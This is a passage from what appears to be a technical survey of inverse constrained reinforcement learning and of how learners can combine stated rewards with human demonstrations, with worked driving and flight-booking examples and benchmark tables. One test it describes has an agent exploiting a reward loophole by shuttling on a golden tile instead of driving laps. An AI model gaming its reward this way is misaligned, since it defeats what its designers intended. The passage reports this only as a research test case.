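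The rule ignores the number of recordings. If the only recording were one trip along the main road, the algorithm would ban the ring road too, since this would lower the divergence by 0.30. But a driver who was free to use the ring road would leave it out of a single trip 74% of the time. The same driver would leave it out of all ten trips only 5% of the time, so ten trips without the ring road are much better evidence of a ban, but banning it lowers the divergence by 0.30 in both cases.

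The scale of the stated reward also matters, and "as fast as possible" doesn't specify it. If the penalty for each turn is 0.1 instead of 1, the model predicts that drivers will be less careful about time. After the first two bans, it predicts that 28% of trips will use the harbour road, so the algorithm bans that road as well.

#### Simulated walkers and real ones

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9 by 9 grid with bans they had chosen. Simulated agents supplied 100 demonstrations of travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The algorithm found bans of all three kinds, on a state, an action and a feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway.

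The researchers judged success by the share of inferred bans that were false and by the remaining divergence between the predictions and the demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the inferred bans were false. A close match is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right prohibitions.

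In their second test, sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, which the researchers divided into cells one foot wide. Nobody stated the reward this time, so the researchers used maximum entropy IRL to infer it from earlier walks across the empty space. Their algorithm correctly banned cells in the middle of the obstacle. It did not ban every cell the obstacle covered, but its bans made visits to the rest unlikely. It also banned three unobstructed cells.

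A ban inferred this way may reflect limits on the demonstrator's abilities as well as rules it chose to follow. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car might never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s² because of its engine. The algorithm treats both limits alike. Only the speed limit should carry over to a more powerful car, but the recordings don't show which limit came from a rule and which from the engine.

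### Learning what is allowed in continuous spaces

A robot's joints can take any angle, so a learner can't test possible bans individually. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of bans with a neural network ζ(s,a), whose output between 0 and 1 estimates whether an action is allowed. A path's score is the product of the scores of its steps. Learning alternates between two updates:

1. Train a policy to earn as much stated reward as possible while almost entirely avoiding actions with low scores.
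2. Change the network in the direction (average of ∇log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ over the policy's own paths).

The second update raises the scores of what the demonstrators did and lowers the scores of what the policy did. In the two-bridge example, the first policy crosses the lower bridge, so the scores there fall. The next policy uses the upper bridge, like the expert, so the two averages cancel. An extra term in the objective favours scores near 1, to avoid forbidding more than necessary.

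One test used a stated reward with a loophole. An agent was meant to drive laps around a track and earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a golden tile, but it could earn more by moving back and forth on one tile than by driving laps. Demonstrations of proper laps, produced by a program, were enough for the method to learn constraints that made the agent complete laps.

The researchers then used two simulated robots, a cheetah and an ant, that earn reward for covering distance. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade positions more than 3 units behind the start. Programs trained under this rule supplied the demonstrations. Success meant committing few violations per step and earning a high reward in an environment that ends the episode at the first violation. The method matched the demonstrators, but so did a variant of the imitation method GAIL that also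 received the stated reward.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers transferred the constraints learned on the ant to two other robots, a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an ant with two disabled legs. With the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method, both robots performed as well as the demonstrators. The constraint from the GAIL variant prevented every violation, but it forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots given no constraint. Preventing violations is therefore not enough to show that a learner has found the right rule.

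### Limits that hold on average

Some limits allow exceptions. "Do not use more than 3 units of energy" might apply to every trip, or only to the average over many trips. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, infer limits of the second kind. They fix a budget β and learn a cost function c, again alternating between two steps:

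1. Find the policy with the highest stated reward whose average total cost is at most β, and add it to a collection.
2. Choose c to make the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's average total cost at or below β.

The inferred constraint rules out policies that earn more reward than the demonstrator's, one after another, until the best policy it still allows is the demonstrator's own. Gaurav and colleagues prove that this happens if there are finitely many policies, rewards are never negative and no other policy earns exactly the demonstrator's total reward.

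Their proof also shows that such a result may reveal little about the true limit. It uses a cost function proportional to the stated reward, c = βR/J, where J is the demonstrator's total reward. A policy then stays within the budget exactly when it earns no more than the demonstrator. The rule "never do better than the demonstrator" therefore explains any demonstration. In the six-block town, this rule would forbid any trip to the airport in fewer than four moves. A car could obey it and still enter the school street, then turn up into the top row and reach the airport from there. The theorem excludes such a case by assuming that no other policy ties with the demonstrator.

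In their experiments, Gaurav and colleagues replaced the lowest-cost policy in step 2 with a weighted mixture of the whole collection, which is easier to compute but has no guarantee. They used demonstrations from programs trained under known constraints, so they could measure the squared error between the learned and the true constraint. The reported errors are averages over five runs.

| Environment | GAIL variant | Anwar and colleagues' method | Gaurav and colleagues' method |
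|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 grid, layout A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 7 by 7 grid, layout B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Balancing a pole, kept to the right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Balancing a pole, kept near the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Cheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The new method had the smallest error throughout. The cheetah trained with Anwar and colleagues' method moved more like the demonstrator, even though that method's constraint was much less accurate.

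When 10% of moves in the first grid went in a random direction, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02, but at 50% it was back at 0.08. Gaurav and colleagues explain that random moves take demonstrators to more states, which provides more information until the demonstrations become too noisy. The rocket pilots' unusual starting speeds had a similar benefit, though here the variety is accidental.

### What recorded drivers seemed to obey

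Gaurav and colleagues also used recordings of people driving. Their first set was about 100 vehicle trajectories from HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways. The task was to drive the length of a stretch of road without hitting anyone. The learned cost could depend only on the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front.

The method inferred that a car should keep 60 to 80 metres from the vehicle ahead at 72 km/h, and 125 to 150 metres at 144 km/h, measured between the centres of the vehicles. Both ranges amount to a gap of three to four seconds. The other two methods gave similar distances at the lower speed but 160 to 180 metres at the higher one.

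Nobody knows what rule these drivers were following, so the researchers could not calculate an error. They counted it a success that the learned limit rose sensibly with speed and prohibited fewer of the situations the drivers had actually been in. These tests are weak because a driver on an empty road has a long gap ahead without trying to keep one. A driver who would rather arrive relaxed than early also gives up some of the stated reward, and a method that assumes everyone wants to arrive early will wrongly infer that the distance is compulsory.

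The second set came from a related collection, ExiD, and contained about 1,000 lane changes with no other vehicles nearby. Under the inferred rule, a car 10 metres from the centre of its target lane must move towards it at 1 m/s or more, while a car 2.5 metres away may move sideways at any speed. The GAIL variant and Anwar and colleagues' method found no sensible rule.

However, a car whose goal is to reach a lane will steer towards it anyway, so the rule adds little to the stated goal. The researchers had also selected only recordings in which the driver completed a lane change, so the data left out any drivers who began one and turned back. Their absence could easily look like a prohibition on turning back.

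### Allowing for uncertainty about the rule

When few demonstrations are available, many different constraints fit them. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a Bayesian method that represents this uncertainty. For each state and action, a neural network produces a probability distribution over how acceptable the action is, instead of a single score. Training then requires the policy to satisfy constraints drawn from these distributions, which makes it more cautious where the demonstrations provide little evidence.

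The same paper introduced seven standard tests. Five use simulated robots that must stay on one side of a line. The other two are highway tasks built from 3,041 scenes of recorded HighD traffic, in which a car must stay below 40 m/s or keep at least 20 metres from other cars. The surrounding traffic follows the recordings, but the demonstrator is a program trained to obey the limit. Liu and colleagues used a trained program because a benchmark needs known limits, and nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers observe.

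They measured success by how often a trained agent broke the true limit and how much reward it collected before doing so. The violation rates over 100 test runs were as follows.

| Task | GAIL variant | Anwar and colleagues' method | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 88% | 59% |
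| Highway, speed limit | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, minimum distance | 19% | 41% | 31% |

The GAIL variant's agents broke the fewest rules on the highway but drove badly, scoring −19.3 and −17.0 in the two highway tasks, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method earned the most reward in four of the seven tasks, but it broke the distance rule in almost a third of its runs, even though each highway task had only one simple rule to learn. When the demonstrator had to obey both highway rules at once, the learners' violation rates hardly changed but their rewards fell considerably.

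*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose how cautious the learner should be by setting a confidence level. Let φ be the fraction of people who would consider a given path safe. The learner represents its uncertainty about φ with a Beta distribution, which we can think of as a record of how many comparable paths were safe and how many were not. Earlier methods used the mean of this distribution. At a confidence level of 90%, this method uses the 10th percentile, which φ exceeds with 90% probability.

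With n comparable safe demonstrations and no evidence of danger, the 10th percentile is 0.1^(1/(n+1)), which is 0.32 for one demonstration, 0.79 for nine and 0.98 for 99. An agent with few demonstrations therefore avoids almost everything it has not seen, and its constraint loosens as it receives more. If the best policy under the constraint gets less reward than the user requires, the method returns a notice that more demonstrations are needed.

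A designer could use that report to collect recordings where they are most needed. But the stated confidence depends on which paths count as comparable, which a neural network determines by comparing each path with the demonstrations. If it compares them badly, inferences stated with 90% confidence may not be right nine times in ten.

### Prohibitions and penalties

A learned penalty could also keep an agent off the lower bridge, but it may stop working when conditions change, as it did for the school street when roadworks lengthened the detour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, in which the shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain state, while the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it. Demonstrators always take the second path, so a learner can explain their behaviour by forbidding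 the state or by penalising it by any amount greater than 1.

Suppose the learner chooses a penalty of 1.5, and the second path earns only 8 in a new environment. The shortest path now scores 8.5 after the penalty, so the agent takes it. An agent that had learned a prohibition would still take the path worth 8.

This does not make the prohibition better in general. It is right if the state contains a lion, but if the state contains a toll booth that charges 1.5, the agent with the prohibition gives up half a point for no reason, and would give up far more where the alternative path was worse. People who kept to the second path even when it earned only 2 would show that the penalty was at least 8, which makes a toll less plausible. But no finite number of recordings can distinguish a prohibition from a sufficiently large penalty.

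#### Whether ordinary IRL is enough

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like Anwar and colleagues' are more complicated than they need to be. To keep a policy within its limits, these methods usually subtract λ times the cost from its reward and adjust λ until the policy complies. They therefore solve a problem with three nested parts:

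max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π of V(demonstrator) − V(π),

where V is the average total of R − λc. The cost c and the multiplier λ are both unknown, and only their product affects the result. If multiplying an allowed cost function by a positive number always gives another allowed cost function, the learner can find the product directly and drop λ. What remains is IRL with the stated reward as a fixed term, which is the same sum R_stated + g that a designer uses to learn a correction from demonstrations, with g = −c.

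Hugessen and colleagues compared this simpler method with Anwar and colleagues' on the five benchmark robots. They made three changes to ordinary IRL: a term that keeps the cost of demonstrated actions near zero, separate estimates of future reward and future cost, and periodic resets of part of the network. Over five training runs per robot, the modified version earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four summary statistics, and broke the rules significantly less often on three of them. The demonstrators were again programs obeying known limits.

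Besides treating λ differently, the simpler method used a newer algorithm for training policies. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt Anwar and colleagues' method with that algorithm, the rebuilt version performed poorly. Results also varied widely between runs. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that plain IRL can compete with the more complicated methods, but they do not claim that it is always better.

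In their survey, Liu and colleagues accept that dropping λ makes learning more stable, but they doubt that the result will transfer. They argue that to turn a learned penalty back into a constraint, a designer has to recover λ, which means solving the constrained problem after all. Hugessen and colleagues reply that the learned cost is already the right constraint except for its scale, and that a designer can fit a new multiplier in each new task.

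The scale of the costs doesn't seem to matter when prohibitions are absolute. If every action with a positive cost is forbidden, doubling all the costs leaves the same actions forbidden. The scale does matter when the agent has a budget, because doubling the costs without changing the budget halves how much costly activity the agent is allowed.

#### Where a penalty cannot replace a budget

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove two results that limit the use of IRL here. Both depend on the fact that the best way to use a budget may be to act at random.

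In the six-block town, suppose drivers may pass the school on at most a quarter of their trips. A driver in a hurry does best by passing it on exactly a quarter. An ordinary reward makes this mixture optimal only if both routes are equally good, but then passing the school on every trip is optimal too. An agent that maximises the inferred reward may therefore break the limit, even though the reward explains the demonstrations perfectly. Lindner and colleagues' first result is that in some problems every reward IRL could return has this flaw.

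Their second result is that two tasks with the same limit may need different penalties. On ordinary days, each turn scores −1. Without discounting, the detour then scores −4 and the school route −2 minus the penalty, so the driver is willing to mix the routes only if the penalty is 2. On urgent days, each turn scores −3, so the routes score −12 and −6 minus the penalty, and the penalty has to be 6. The rule "at most a quarter of trips" works on both days. If the school street were banned completely, one large penalty would also work on both.

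Gaurav and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Glazier and colleagues that learns a negative reward and adds it to the given one. This makes penalized paths less likely but does not rule them out.

### Shared rules and different goals

Most of these methods assume a known reward because otherwise many combinations of rewards and constraints would fit the same behaviour. But an observer rarely knows the reward, since people on the same road have different destinations and tastes. Lindner and colleagues show that the rules these people share can still be partly inferred without knowing their rewards.

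The CoCoRL method assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features and that every demonstrator stays within the limits. Suppose one driver passes the school on 10% of trips and averages 3.8 turns, and another passes it on 30% and averages 3.4. If both stay within the same limits, a driver who behaves like the first on some days and like the second on others also stays within them on average, whatever those limits are. CoCoRL therefore permits every policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrators'. For a new task, it searches this set for the best policy. It doesn't require the demonstrators to be optimal or their goals to be known.

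The method's caution can produce odd results. In this example, it would not permit a car to avoid the school street altogether, because that would take 4 turns per trip, more than either driver averages. The demonstrations don't rule out a limit of 3.8 turns. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set larger than the one the method permits is guaranteed to be safe. A designer who could state that passing the school is never good, and that nobody limits the length of a trip, would remove the problem.

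If the demonstrators are optimal for a wide enough variety of goals, the permitted set eventually contains the best safe policy for any new goal of the same kind. The researchers tested CoCoRL in grid worlds and a driving simulation. It learned rules that kept driving safe and carried over to new tasks, while IRL-based alternatives often learned unsafe policies. In their opening example, the agent learns to drive straight through a junction from recordings of cars turning left and right.

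A method from 2026 tries to recover the different goals as well as the shared rules. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, begin with recordings that carry no label saying who made them or why. Their algorithm, MOCI, repeats three steps:

1. For each recording, calculate the probability that it came from each type of demonstrator.
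2. Fit a set of reward weights to each type by maximum entropy IRL, counting each recording in proportion to that probability.
3. Ban the unvisited state whose removal makes the whole collection of recordings most probable, and continue until a further ban adds too little.

The third step is Scobee and Sastry's search applied to several rewards at once. The test used a 6 by 6 grid of grass, rock, water and plain ground. Two programs each supplied ten trips to the same corner, one preferring grass and the other rock. The researchers barred both from the water. MOCI correctly banned the water cells, but it also banned several cells of plain ground that neither program had visited.

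Scobee and Sastry's method uses the stated reward to estimate how surprising it is that nobody entered a cell. MOCI has no stated reward, so it has to estimate this from the same 20 trips it uses to choose the bans. If a person told MOCI that both travellers wanted a short route, and roughly how much they would go out of their way for grass or rock, it would have a separate reason not to ban some of the cells nobody entered.

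## Treating the statement as evidence that may be wrong

A stated objective helps a learner only if it is true. If it is false and the learner treats it as a hard constraint, the learner can never correct the error.

Suppose a designer gives the car in the six-block town the weights (−1, 0), but the driver whose trips it records has the weights (−1, −3). Without discounting, these weights again predict detours on 12% and 73% of trips respectively. By Bayes' rule, after n detours in a row,

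odds of −3 against 0 = (prior odds) × (0.73 / 0.12)ⁿ.

Each detour multiplies the odds of −3 by about 6.1. If the learner initially gives −3 a one-in-a-thousand chance, four detours make it more likely than not. A hard limit that rules out −3 sets its prior odds to zero, and they stay zero however many detours the learner sees.

If the learner also estimates how consistent the driver is, the error distorts that estimate too. With the school weight held at 0, no level of consistency predicts a detour rate above 50%, so the best fit is a driver who chooses at random. The learner then discounts that driver's other choices as well.

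### A reward that worked where its designer tried it

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and her reward omits lava because she never thought of it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in every test, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she considers lava harmless.

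Their assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment where she tries it. Write w̃ for the stated weights, w for the true ones, and φ̃ for the average feature totals the robot produces in the test environment when it pursues w̃. Then

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Multiplying by a prior P(w) gives the posterior for the true weights.

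If the car's designer tested it in a village without a school, neither φ̃ nor the feature totals in Z(w) include a school street. The school weight then has no effect on the likelihood, and the learner's belief about it stays the same as the prior. If the tests did include the school street, a stated weight of 0 is evidence about the true weight. Suppose β is 1 and the designer could have written either (−1, 0) or (−1, −3). She writes (−1, 0) with probability 0.88 if it is correct and 0.27 if (−1, −3) is correct.

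To add demonstrations, the learner multiplies this posterior by the probability of each recorded trip under w and normalises the result. If the two candidates have even prior odds, the probability that the true school weight is −3 changes as follows.

| How the learner uses the statement | No trips | One detour | Three detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidence, from tests that included the school | 23% | 65% | 98.6% |
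| Evidence, from tests without a school | 50% | 86% | 99.6% |

In larger problems Z(w) is hard to compute, because the learner has to work out what the robot would do under every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other runs maximum entropy IRL as if the designer had given β demonstrations in the test environment with feature totals φ̃, so it treats the stated reward as equivalent to a set of demonstrations.

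### Planning when the reward is uncertain

An agent that maximises expected reward gains little caution from such a posterior, because with a linear reward this is the same as planning with the average weights. The lava robot instead draws a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and chooses the path that

maximises Σₜ min over sampled w of w·φ(sₜ).

The robot scores each step using the sampled reward that rates that step lowest. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

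Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding a constant to every feature can change which path has the best worst case, even though it never changes which path is best on average. The researchers subtracted the average features from the test environment, so the robot falls back on behaviour similar to what its designer saw. In a preliminary comparison, this worked better than using the starting state as the reference point.

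The training maps were grids of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the later maps included 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava that was always zero in training. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot using inverse reward design largely avoided lava in both versions, while the robot that took the stated reward literally often drove onto it.

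A harder version had no lava feature. Each type of terrain produced 50 noisy measurements, and the stated reward came from a regression on 1,000 samples of safe terrain. Inverse reward design still helped about as much as before. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label terrain as grass, dirt or target and then assigned rewards to the labels, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot could consider possible rewards.

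No person designed a reward in these tests. In the simpler versions, the researchers drew the stated reward at random. They point out that a robot this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava, and suggest that it use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

### One model for words, actions and corrections

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to almost anything a person does that bears on the reward. Their model needs two ingredients: the set of options the person chose from, and a rule ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The person then chooses option c with probability

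P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over all the options c′.

| Evidence | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible path | The path itself |
| Stated reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the robot does with it in the test environment |
| Instruction in words | Every relevant instruction | An even mix of the paths that comply with it |
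| Push on a robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Stopping there, or carrying on |

The instructions a person chose not to give also carry information about what they want. A robot that stands still obeys "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have told it to.

The formula still multiplies the probabilities of separate pieces of evidence, but each piece now has its own β. Multiplying them requires the pieces to be independent, which is a strong condition. For example, a designer who writes a reward after watching the drivers the car will learn from may repeat their mistakes, and the formula would count each repeated mistake twice.

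As β grows without limit, the model becomes a set of inequalities requiring the chosen option to be at least as good as every other. These hard limits are the special case of a person who never errs. They still apply only to what would have happened in the test environment. The designer tested in a village without a school, so even an infinite β leaves the school weight open. (−1, 0) therefore becomes binding only if the tests would have exposed a mistake.

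Jeon and colleagues illustrate the combination with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against distance from a table and a person. They start with 1,371 candidate weight vectors and use the inequality version. A stated reward that works in two training scenes leaves many candidates, some of which bring the arm too close to the person in new scenes. Adding one improved path and one comparison between two paths leaves only weights that give the right path in all four scenes. The answers came from a known true reward, so the example shows how the sources complement each other when none is wrong.

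#### How much to trust each source

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that after a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality level β rises. If the designer writes (−1, 0) when she means (−1, −3), and her tests include the school, her choice loses one unit of reward. Under the true weights, her choice has a probability of 27% if β is 1, 0.7% if β is 5 and 0.005% if β is 10.

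Underestimating β does less harm than overestimating it. If a person chose optimally, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β, and a low value only makes the learner less certain. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the low side. It is better still to estimate β separately for each type of feedback, by giving people a known reward and recording how well they pursue it. In simulations and a user study, this improved the inferred rewards, even when people's errors were systematic and did not follow the model.

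### When word and deed conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) shows where multiplying probabilities fails, using the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Perhaps she only said toast to impress her friends, and the model of her words is wrong. Or she may want to eat better but give in to cake in weak moments, and the model of her behaviour is wrong. Each model alone gives a confident answer, but every reward that makes one piece of evidence likely makes the other very unlikely, so the product of the two probabilities is tiny for every reward. Normalising the product still gives a confident answer, which depends on which extreme error the two models assign a slightly higher probability.

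The simplest Bayesian way to combine the statement and the demonstrations does not detect conflict between them. Suppose each source reports the true weights plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is flat. The posterior is centred halfway between the two reports, with a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight. That width is the same whether the reports agree perfectly or differ by 8.

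#### Booking a flight

An assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice. She has asked for the shortest, so the assistant infers weights of [−1, −9] on dollars and hours. But she has usually taken cheap flights in the past, which suggests [−9, −1]. The choice depends on the ratio of the two weights, which is the number of dollars Alice would pay to save an hour. The last column gives the values of b for which each flight is best when the assistant mixes the two vectors as b[−1, −9] + (1 − b)[−9, −1].

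| Flight | Score from her statement | Score from her behaviour | Best if an hour is worth | Best if b is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | Less than $0.25 | Below 0.125 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | $0.25 to $1.33 | 0.125 to 0.59 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | $1.33 to $3 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | More than $3 | Above 0.81 |

Alice's statement implies that an hour is worth $9 to her, and her behaviour implies 11 cents. The plain average of the two vectors is [−5, −5], under which the $2 flight is best. Dividing the behaviour vector by 9 gives [−1, −0.11], which ranks every possible flight the same way, but the average becomes [−1, −4.6], under which the $9 flight is best. The choice of flight therefore depends on the scale of the vectors, which neither her statement nor her behaviour determines.

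The assistant can avoid this problem by asking Alice. Her answer to "Would you pay $4 more to arrive three hours sooner?" would narrow the choice to either the two cheaper flights or the two faster ones, and one more question would settle it. If the assistant measures losses in dollars and considers her statement and her behaviour equally likely to be right, its best guess without asking is the $9 flight. That flight costs Alice nothing if her statement was right and about $7.10 if her behaviour was, an average of $3.55. A question is worthwhile if answering it would bother her less than losing $3.55.

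Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, built a system that works this way. It forms a rough belief about the weights from demonstrations, then asks people to choose between paths, selecting questions that are both informative and easy to answer. A question about whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour would halve the possible speeds, but nobody could answer it reliably. In user studies with a robot arm, the system learned rewards more efficiently than the alternatives, and people preferred it.

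### Four requirements for combining rewards

Instead of deciding who is right about Alice, Krasheninnikov and colleagues look for a distribution over rewards that is broad enough to be safe. They assume that the agent will use the distribution to choose questions, and to avoid destroying options it may need once it knows more. This leads to four requirements:

1. Each feature's weight may be wrong in one source and right in the other, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from either source.
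2. It should include rewards for all intermediate trade-offs, so that each of Alice's four flights remains possible.
3. Where the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, the combined rewards should too. In the strongest version, this holds feature by feature.
4. The behaviours that the two rewards produce should be about equally common, so that a reward written with larger numbers does not drown out the other.

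The first and third requirements are in tension, because protecting against more kinds of error means treating less of what the sources agree on as settled.

#### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The researchers' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviour that the rewards produce instead of their weights. To draw one reward from the distribution, it does the following:

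1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of paths, each from an agent that pursues the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise.
3. Run a form of maximum entropy IRL on the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

The feature expectations of each resulting reward are a weighted average of those of the two original rewards. Following any reward from the distribution is therefore at least as good, by the true reward, as following the worse of the two originals. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents for all the mixed rewards in the first requirement.

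The comparison included five simpler methods. Additive adds the two rewards with a chosen weight, as the vase robot did. Gaussian is the noisy-report model above. A third method uses all weighted averages of the two reward vectors, and a fourth uses all weighted averages of the feature-by-feature mixtures. The last picks one of those mixtures at random.

| Method | Feature-by-feature mixtures | Intermediate trade-offs | Keeps agreed behaviour | Balance |
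|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | No | Medium | No |
| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Averages of the two rewards | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Averages of the mixtures | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Random mixture | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

MIRD's failure on trade-offs matters for Alice. Its simulated agents nearly always book the $1 or the $9 flight, so the inferred reward has to make the two flights in between less attractive. Dollars and hours add up to 7 and 8 for those two flights, and to 10 for each of the others. If half the simulated bookings come from each agent, the best-fitting reward therefore gives positive weight to both cost and travel time. The guarantee holds for these four flights, but an agent with this reward would book a 20-hour flight for $20 if one appeared.

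#### Cake, toast and pasta

The tests used a small grid in which an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. None of these steps can be undone. The agent maximises reward minus a penalty for actions that reduce what it could later achieve under other rewards in the distribution. The researchers ran each test with five random seeds.

In the first test, one reward gave 3 for cake and the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. If each source may be wrong about its favourite, pasta could be the right meal and the agent should leave the flour alone. The four methods that cover the feature-by-feature mixtures left it alone. MIRD made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. That is the right choice if the sources can be trusted where they agree, since both rate pasta below their favourite meal.

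In another test, the stated reward favoured cake, and a cake already on the table was weak evidence that people wanted cake. The agent made another cake under every method except Gaussian. The Gaussian posterior for the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that the value is negative, so the agent did not make another.

When one reward favoured toast and the other gave cake a much smaller value, Additive always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF best kept both options open, although they sometimes did nothing when they should have made dough. The researchers did not test how well any of the distributions worked for choosing questions, the use for which intermediate trade-offs matter most.

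### Recent evidence on conflicting sources

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that earlier work rarely combined more than two or three kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines four: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and signals to stop. Each kind has its own likelihood, and one neural network learns the reward they share. On two of the test grids, this method reached 100% and 95% of the best possible performance, compared with 55% and 47% when a separate reward was learned from each kind of feedback and the rewards were averaged.

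The researchers then corrupted one source at a time without telling the learner. The learner kept the following shares of its normal performance on two grids.

| Corrupted source | That source alone | All four sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% and 25% | 90% and 90% |
| Ratings | 72% and 51% | 100% and 100% |
| Stop signals | 35% and 22% | 100% and 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% and 10% | 38% and 50% |

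Combining sources made up for every kind of corruption except bad demonstrations. It failed there even though the learner had only one demonstration on each grid, compared with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. The learner assumed a β of 10 for a demonstrator whose real β was 0.1. Ghosal and colleagues' result explains why such overconfidence is damaging. All the feedback was simulated, and none of it was a stated reward, but a method that combines a statement with demonstrations has the same risk.

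Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of their later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions, compared with 65% with no information about the person. The earlier choices predicted better for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. People could not reliably tell which worked better for them.

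The two sources led to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. A designer who gives both sources to a language model therefore gets a balance between them that nobody chose. The experiment's design also favours behaviour, because it scores both sources by how well they predict further behaviour. If Alice wants to stop eating cake, perfectly predicting her next order doesn't help her.

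Economists who combine surveys with records of actual choices face the same question. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), earlier methods had to limit how much the preferences behind survey answers could differ from those behind actual choices.

Some apparent conflicts between what people say and what they choose come from the features used to describe their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who reported how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised a quality favoured responses from models that others considered strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on automatic measures of that quality taken from the text. A learner that relied on those measures would wrongly infer that people do not mean what they say, because its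 measurements are faulty.

### Choosing between a limit and evidence

A hard limit assumes only that the statement is true wherever the agent will work, so it needs no β, no list of things the person might have said and no model of their mistakes. It also protects the statement from bad demonstrations. Without that protection, a passenger could correctly tell the car that the school weight is −3, and the car could then learn from hurried drivers who pass the school on every trip. Each such trip favours a weight of 0 by 3.3 to 1, so six trips would overturn the statement even if the car started out 99.9% sure of it. This calculation treats the trips as independent evidence, but six trips by one driver may reflect a single bad habit.

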